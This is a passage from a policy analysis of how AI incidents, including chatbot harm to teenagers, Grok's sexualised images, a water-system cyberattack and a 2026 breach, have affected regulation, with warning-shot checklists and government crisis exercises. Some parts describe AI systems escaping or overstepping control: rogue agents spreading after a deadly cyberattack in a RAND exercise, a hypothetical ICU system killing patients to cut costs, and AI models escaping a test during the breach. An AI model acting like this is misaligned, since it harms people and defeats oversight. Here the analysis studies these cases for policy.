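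Republicans and Democrats who disagree about most AI regulation have agreed on the need to protect children. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general from both parties warned AI companies about harm to children. That October, senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. In December 2025, President Trump called for a federal law to override state AI rules, but made an exception for child safety.

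This is partly because people respond more strongly to one named victim than to a large number. In a 2007 experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic, people who read about a hungry seven-year-old girl gave an average of $2.38 out of $5 to charity, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. Raine's father and Garcia each told a Senate hearing about their own son, which was more affecting than a table of risks could be.

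A child is also harder to blame than an adult. OpenAI's lawyers argued in court that Adam Raine had misused ChatGPT, partly because its terms barred minors from using it without a parent's consent. That argument may have legal merit, but few politicians would want to repeat it. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) quotes Gill Whitehead, a visiting fellow at Oxford, on society's "very low tolerance for harm to children." Child safety suits both parties, since Republicans can present a law as protecting families and Democrats as holding companies to account. Both had also spent years drafting similar rules for social media.

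The evidence was also unusually accessible, because these parents could read the conversations themselves, whereas after most AI accidents the company holds the logs. The conversations don't show whether a child would have lived without the chatbot, and Andrew Strait of Britain's AI Security Institute told the same conference that such causal links are hard to prove. But legislators can act on much weaker proof than a court needs.

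It is hard to say how much the victims' age mattered. In 2023 a Belgian newspaper reported that a man in his thirties had killed himself after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot, and no comparable wave of legislation followed. But his family stayed anonymous, and far fewer people used chatbots then.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and people can use it on his social network, X. In late December 2025, users began tagging it under photographs of women, and sometimes of children, with requests such as "put her in a bikini", as WBHM's *Elon Musk’s X faces bans and investigations over nonconsensual bikini images* describes. Grok posted many of the results publicly. Governments responded within weeks:

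- On 10 January 2026 Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok, and Malaysia followed the next day. They were the first countries to do so, according to Berry (2026), in *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*.
- On 12 January Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation that could end in a ban.
- On 13 January the US Senate passed a bill to let victims sue the people who make such images. It had passed a similar bill in 2024.
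- On 26 January the European Commission opened its own investigation, as The Herald (2026) reported. It had already ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year, according to The Jakarta Post (2026).

By 15 January, X had said that Grok would no longer undress real people in photographs (Abo Marq, 2026, *Indonesia and Malaysia Ban X’s Grok After Backlash Over Creating Undressed Images*). Malaysia and Indonesia lifted their blocks within about three weeks of imposing them. Britain's response may last longer. In 2025 Parliament had made it a crime to create intimate images of adults without their consent, but the government did not bring the offence into force until February 2026.

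Most of this was misuse, because users asked for the images. Developers can usually blame users for misuse, but that defence failed here because the same company ran the chatbot and the network that published its images. This also made Grok much easier to control than the deepfake software that anonymous users share, because regulators could threaten a single company that was able to change the product.

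### The attack on Minnesota's water systems

On 26 and 27 July 2026, less than a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach, attackers disrupted the computer controls of more than 30 water systems in Minnesota. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the treatment plant in the town of Braham went offline and that Maple Plain declared a local emergency. Water companies in at least seven states reported incidents, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026).

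No one has confirmed whether the attackers used AI. The timing doesn't prove that they did, because hackers had disrupted water and power systems long before AI agents could help them. Even if the attackers did use AI, they might have done much the same harm without it.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026) reported that American intelligence agencies judged Iran probably responsible for the cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) treated the attacks as a possible part of the Iran war. People who blame a foreign enemy are more likely to call for retaliation or better-protected water plants than for rules on AI developers. The public never had good reason to think of the attack as an AI incident, so it would be wrong to count it as one that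 failed to change AI policy.

### How the incidents compare

No minister or governor lost office over any of these incidents. The authorities that acted fastest already had the power to suspend a permit or block a website, but those measures usually applied to one company. The table gives the time to the first significant official action.

| Incident | Victims | AI's part | Who could already act | Time to first action | What lasted |
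|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | A pedestrian, killed | Clear, but the operator shared the blame | Arizona's governor | 8 days | No federal law; Uber resumed testing after nine months |
| Cruise, 2023 | A pedestrian, seriously injured | Clear once officials had the full facts | California's DMV | 22 days | Cruise never regained its driverless permits; the DMV gained more flexible powers in 2026 |
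| Chatbots and young people, from 2024 | Teenagers who died, and their families | Conversations on record, but causation disputed | Courts and state attorneys general | About a year from the first lawsuit to California's law | California's law; state lawsuits continue |
| Grok images, 2025–26 | Women and children | Clear | Regulators who could block or investigate X | About two weeks after the images drew wide attention | Temporary blocks; a British offence in force |
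| Minnesota water systems, 2026 | Residents of more than 30 communities | Unconfirmed | State and federal security agencies | Within days | No AI rules traced to it |

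## Predictions of which AI incidents would change policy

Many people who worry about advanced AI expect governments to do little until an incident frightens them. They often call such an incident a "warning shot" but disagree on how bad it has to be. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a research page on the history of technology, quotes a definition that requires a global catastrophe, but most writers count much less severe incidents. The page uses "warning sign" for any event that increases concern, harmful or not.

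*Preparing for a warning shot* gives the usual reason to expect action after such an incident, which is that governments find it much easier to respond to a failure that has already happened than to justify rules against an abstract and unlikely danger. Pauses, limits on deployment and compulsory oversight might therefore be open to discussion only after an incident. Milder rules can pass without one, as California's SB 53 did.

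Researchers' predictions of which AI incidents would change policy are mostly checklists. They rarely include a probability or a date, which makes them hard to test.

### Eight conditions for a warning shot

In August 2026, researchers who want to halt work on superintelligence (AI more intelligent than all humans) published a checklist for warning shots. They argued that a successful one must meet eight conditions:

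- It is likely to happen.
- It comes early enough for governments to prevent something worse.
- It is visceral, meaning that it makes a strong impression.
- It is sudden, so that people don't get used to the harm gradually.
- It surprises the people it needs to persuade.
- People attribute it to AI, whether or not AI was really responsible.
- It leads to a backlash against further AI development.
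- A workable policy is ready and has well-placed supporters.

They then judged several kinds of event against the first seven conditions, leaving out the last because it depends little on the event. They doubted that any of these events would lead to the response they want.

| Event | What would get attention | Why it might not restrain AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted pandemic | Sudden, deadly harm | Its origin may stay in dispute, and AI would help fight it |
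| AI in military command systems | Little, because the change is gradual and mostly secret | Commanders see large benefits and few costs |
| Armed robots policing or fighting people | Shocking footage | People may blame the police or the manufacturer, and robots spare soldiers' lives |
| Much better drone software | A small force beating a far larger one | Other armies would want the same software |
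| AI-assisted attack on critical infrastructure | Disruption to daily life | People may blame a foreign enemy, or want AI to defend the networks |

An AI-assisted pandemic has the largest gap between the harm it would cause and its likely effect on AI policy, because the AI's role would be hard to prove. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from. Investigators would have to find the virus's origin and then show that an AI model had made a real difference. The developer's logs might prove it, but the company may not have kept them or may prefer to hide them. Attackers could also spread their questions over several accounts, or use a model that runs on their own computers.

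Even clear proof that AI had helped cause a pandemic might not turn people against it, because AI would probably also help develop the vaccine. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Nate Soares co-wrote, describes a scenario in which companies argue that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, so they must hurry to build a better AI for pandemic defence.

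Military uses of AI may fail to change policy because people get used to them. Ukraine's defence ministry reported nearly 24,500 missions by ground robots in the first quarter of 2026, and the news caused no global alarm. Robots attacking a crowd in a rich democracy might cause such alarm, but by then people will have seen years of similar footage from wars.

Attacks on infrastructure are easier to notice, but the disruption has to last to change policy. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which drew little attention outside cybersecurity. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. The company shut the pipeline, and drivers queued for petrol. Within weeks, the federal government issued new cybersecurity rules for pipeline companies.

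The pipeline rules applied to the industry that the hackers had attacked, and an AI-assisted attack could easily lead to similar rules for the industry it targeted. AI may have had no part in the attack on Minnesota's water systems, so that attack is a poor test of whether a foreign enemy would take the blame for an AI-assisted one.

The checklist sets a high standard for success because its backlash condition requires hostility to AI development itself. A pandemic that led to strict new controls on laboratories and DNA suppliers would fail this condition, even though those industries would face regulatory upheaval. The checklist is therefore better at predicting a halt to AI development than new rules in general. It also fits poorly with the laws on chatbots and children, which followed individual deaths over many months rather than a single sudden event.

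The condition that people attribute the harm to AI may be easier to meet than the pandemic case suggests. AI Impacts links Europe's resistance to genetically modified food to two events that had little to do with genetic modification: the cloning of Dolly the sheep and mad cow disease, which spread because farmers gave cattle feed made from other animals. Opposition to modified organisms rose by double digits in many European countries between 1996 and 1999, and supermarkets removed the products. If those events did contribute, an accident with a fairly simple AI system could also turn people against the most advanced ones.

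### When a crisis leads to an international agreement

Five conditions help a crisis lead to a treaty, according to a separate comparison of past crises including Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, ozone depletion and COVID-19: an existing institution that can bring governments together, clear evidence of the cause, harm that crosses borders, governments with compatible interests, and ready-to-use solutions. Chernobyl met these conditions well. The harm from Three Mile Island stayed within the United States, which could fix its own rules, and no treaty followed.

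The ozone layer is the most encouraging example, because governments acted before the harm became catastrophic. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. Manufacturers resisted regulation for about a decade. In May 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs. Governments later tightened the protocol, and the world has since phased out 98% of ozone-destroying substances compared with 1990 levels.

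Most of the five conditions were in place by 1987. The United Nations Environment Programme had been running negotiations for years. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, accepted international limits in 1986 and said it could have substitutes within about five years. President Ronald Reagan generally disliked regulation, but his secretary of state, George Shultz, found the science convincing and supported a strong treaty. Increased ultraviolet light also threatened people in every country.

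The cause of the ozone hole was less certain at the time than this account implies. Scientists had good reason to think that CFCs damaged ozone, but they did not confirm that CFCs had caused the hole until after the protocol was complete. Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators, later wrote that for this reason the hole had played no part in the talks. AI Impacts is also wrong to list the Vienna Convention, the framework for the protocol, among the hole's results, because governments adopted it in March 1985, two months before the hole became public. The hole probably increased public pressure, but the negotiations were already under way. The ozone treaty is therefore stronger evidence for the value of preparation than for the power of a warning shot.

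*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), argues that the political conditions for an AI treaty do not currently exist. The United States sees no reason to limit its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home. China will not let outsiders inspect its companies' model weights and training. Smaller countries fear losing access to the technology. The paper argues that a crisis may be the only thing that makes rapid progress possible. The crisis could come from misuse, a malfunction, or many services depending on the same few AI providers.

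Chatham House lists four features that make lasting rules more likely after a crisis: the crisis harms the major powers equally, the problem is undeniable, it happens in a field with respected technical experts, and that field already has ways to coordinate. The financial crisis of 2007–08 had all four and led to the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold.

The WannaCry attack had fewer of these features. It infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyber emergencies, but international rules changed little because no institution was in charge.

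According to the paper, crises that hurt every major power offer the best chance of comprehensive rules, but countries can more easily coordinate their responses to narrow, technical crises. These features are hard to combine, though a failure of AI systems in banks around the world might do so. A model from one country that damaged another's power grid would lack both features, since the damaged country would accuse the developer's government and the experts would be on opposite sides.

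Both analyses rely on a handful of well-known cases, and Chatham House chose its three partly because the responses to them differed. There are about as many conditions as cases, so nobody can tell which conditions are essential. The advice to prepare is easier to defend, because drafting a treaty wastes little effort if no crisis comes. Chatham House cites an American-led proposal to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, the greenhouse gases that had replaced many CFCs. Officials had a full draft years before governments agreed to the change in 2016.

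### Whether people would learn from a disaster

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think waiting for a warning shot is a mistake, because people learn from an event only if they already know how to interpret it. One of them imagines an AI system that runs intensive-care machines and kills several thousand patients to reduce costs and suffering. News of the deaths would come from one hospital at a time. One hospital would blame a power cut and another a faulty update, while some families would suspect murder. By the time investigators found the real cause, much of the public would have moved on or settled on another explanation. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* adds that political groups now get such different information that they may not recognise the same warning.

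A near miss can also reassure people. The essayist Gwern, in a comment quoted in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, gives the example of Cold War commanders nearly launching nuclear weapons, which some people take as evidence that the danger was serious and others as evidence that the safeguards worked. An AI system weak enough for people to stop will also tend to look clumsy, and so harmless.

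Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, worries more about governments learning the wrong lesson. He compares this to France in the 1930s, which responded to German rearmament by strengthening the Maginot Line. These fortifications were designed for the previous war, and the German army went round them in 1940. An AI scandal over deepfakes or job losses might similarly lead to laws on those subjects without addressing the most dangerous systems. Unions, employers and media regulators would lead the debate, and specialists in advanced AI may have little say.

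He also argues that only the first shock will have its full effect, because politicians will have taken positions and passed laws before the next one. The history of other industries suggests that later shocks can also bring major changes. The second 737 MAX crash changed far more than the first, and Congress strengthened the 1938 drug law after thalidomide. Early laws can still limit later ones, as the fight over preemption in Congress shows.

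Leicht's practical advice holds up better. He wants investigators to be able to identify AI's part in a disaster while people are still paying attention. He also wants specialists in advanced AI to ally with groups that care about more ordinary harms. The success of child-safety campaigners suggests such alliances could be valuable.

A more optimistic reply is that leaders may act without a disaster once they see that AI threatens their own lives. Politicians could survive a delay in regulating oil tankers or medicines, but an AI system that killed everyone would kill them too. An incident that did little harm could then be enough if it got their attention. Supporters of this view compare AI to nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had exploded one.

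The nuclear comparison gives the optimists little support. Governments that foresaw the bomb's power raced to build it. The first treaty limiting nuclear tests came in 1963, 18 years after Hiroshima and less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. Leaders who come to believe AI is extremely powerful may likewise decide they must have it before their rivals do.

### What officials did in crisis exercises

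Crisis exercises provide some evidence about how officials would respond. The American research organisation RAND ran 52 sessions with nine different scenarios over a year, according to Girven, who works on the exercises.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions in which players advised the American president after a huge cyberattack killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first, nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were still spreading.

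The players' advice depended mainly on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they wanted to treat the attack as an act of war and prepare for a Chinese move against Taiwan. If the agents were acting on their own, they wanted China's help to lock down computer networks. They could not easily do both, so a wrong guess in the first few days could do more damage than a slow investigation.

In every session, some players also wanted to develop more AI for cyberdefence. This supports the prediction that people would use an AI attack to justify more AI, although the same players wanted ways to shut down infected systems.

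Exercises about pandemics had similar results. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions, with 119 participants, of an exercise in which a virus designed with AI escaped by accident. The participants' top priority was better disease surveillance and early warning. They disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them.

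Severance, O'Prey and colleagues (2025) asked 14 senior figures at the Munich Security Conference to consider an even worse scenario, in which extremists use AI tools to engineer a virus that kills 60 million people. Their report, *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, calls for safeguards on AI tools for biology, but also warns against unduly constraining science and recommends using AI to prepare for pandemics. Two participants worked for a company that makes synthetic DNA, so they had professional reasons to value biological research.

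The European exercises posed a harder political problem. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), groups of 15 to 20 senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet ministers. The scenario had criminals using an AI model for cyberattacks. The government had publicly funded the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake.

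The officials lost time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, because they had no agreed threshold. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks. In the second half, a rival model with similar abilities became available for anyone to download, so pressuring the first company could no longer solve the problem.

None of these exercises included real voters, reporters or opposition parties. They show what advisers might recommend in the first weeks, but not whether a legislature would pass a law or a minister would have to resign. The four cyberattack sessions are also a small sample. Of the 50 participants, 33 were analysts and only 17 were current or former government officials.

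In RAND's exercise, the players learned that AI was responsible at the same time as the situation got much worse, so it is hard to tell which changed their advice. RAND could separate the two effects by giving several groups the same attack and changing only its cause.

### Scoring the July 2026 breach

The Hugging Face breach is a partial test of both lists of conditions. The table scores the breach on each condition and combines those that appear on both lists.

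| Condition | List | Did the breach meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Likely and early enough | Warning shot | Yes, in that it happened before any catastrophe |
| Visceral | Warning shot | Weakly, because nobody was hurt |
| Sudden and unexpected | Warning shot | Partly; sceptics said OpenAI had switched off some safeguards |
| Clear link to AI | Both | Yes, OpenAI admitted it within days |
| Backlash | Warning shot | Some, but others stressed AI's value for defence |
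| Response ready | Both | Yes for American law, but no draft treaty was ready |
| Existing institution | Agreement | No international body had powers like those of the nuclear agency |
| Harm across borders | Agreement | Very little |
| Compatible interests | Agreement | No, least of all between the United States and China |

The five conditions correctly imply that the breach would not lead to a treaty, but that was easy to predict because hardly any incident leads to one. An event that met four of the five conditions would be a harder test.

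The warning-shot checklist fits the breach less well. The breach caused no visceral harm and, as the checklist would suggest, no federal law has followed. But it drew much more political attention than the checklist implies for an incident without injuries. That attention also counts against Leicht's claim that near misses have very little political effect. A vivid story about AI models escaping a test may have partly made up for the lack of victims.

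The checklist omits two factors that mattered in Washington. It has no condition for who controls the legislature, although the November elections changed the prospects for AI bills, and none for disagreement among supporters of regulation, who were divided over state laws. Having a response ready is less useful when there are several and they conflict. The checklist also came out a month after the breach, so even a perfect fit would not be a successful forecast.

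### Forecasts of the next incident

Bracy reports that a panel of regulators and researchers discussed three candidates for the next shock in 2026: AI-enabled cyberattacks, harm to children, and failures of critical infrastructure, especially banking. Gill Whitehead, the Oxford fellow, suggested that a banking failure could destroy trust in institutions and governments more than trust in AI. The two checklists hardly cover that possibility because they are about what would change policy, not who would lose office.

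*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported on 9 October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were rehearsing for a public and political revolt after a catastrophe. The executives thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. They expected the public to turn against the companies' leaders, and against President Trump for his reluctance to regulate. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company does not treat such scenarios as inevitable.

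Many industry insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to 12 months, which means between April and October 2027. This is one of the few forecasts with a date, but it lacks a definition of "major" and a count of the insiders who agreed. The executives thought regulation had no chance of passing at the time, but they were hurrying to brief members of Congress because they wanted to influence the laws politicians would turn to after a catastrophe. If they succeed, the industry may have helped write the proposal that is ready when one happens.
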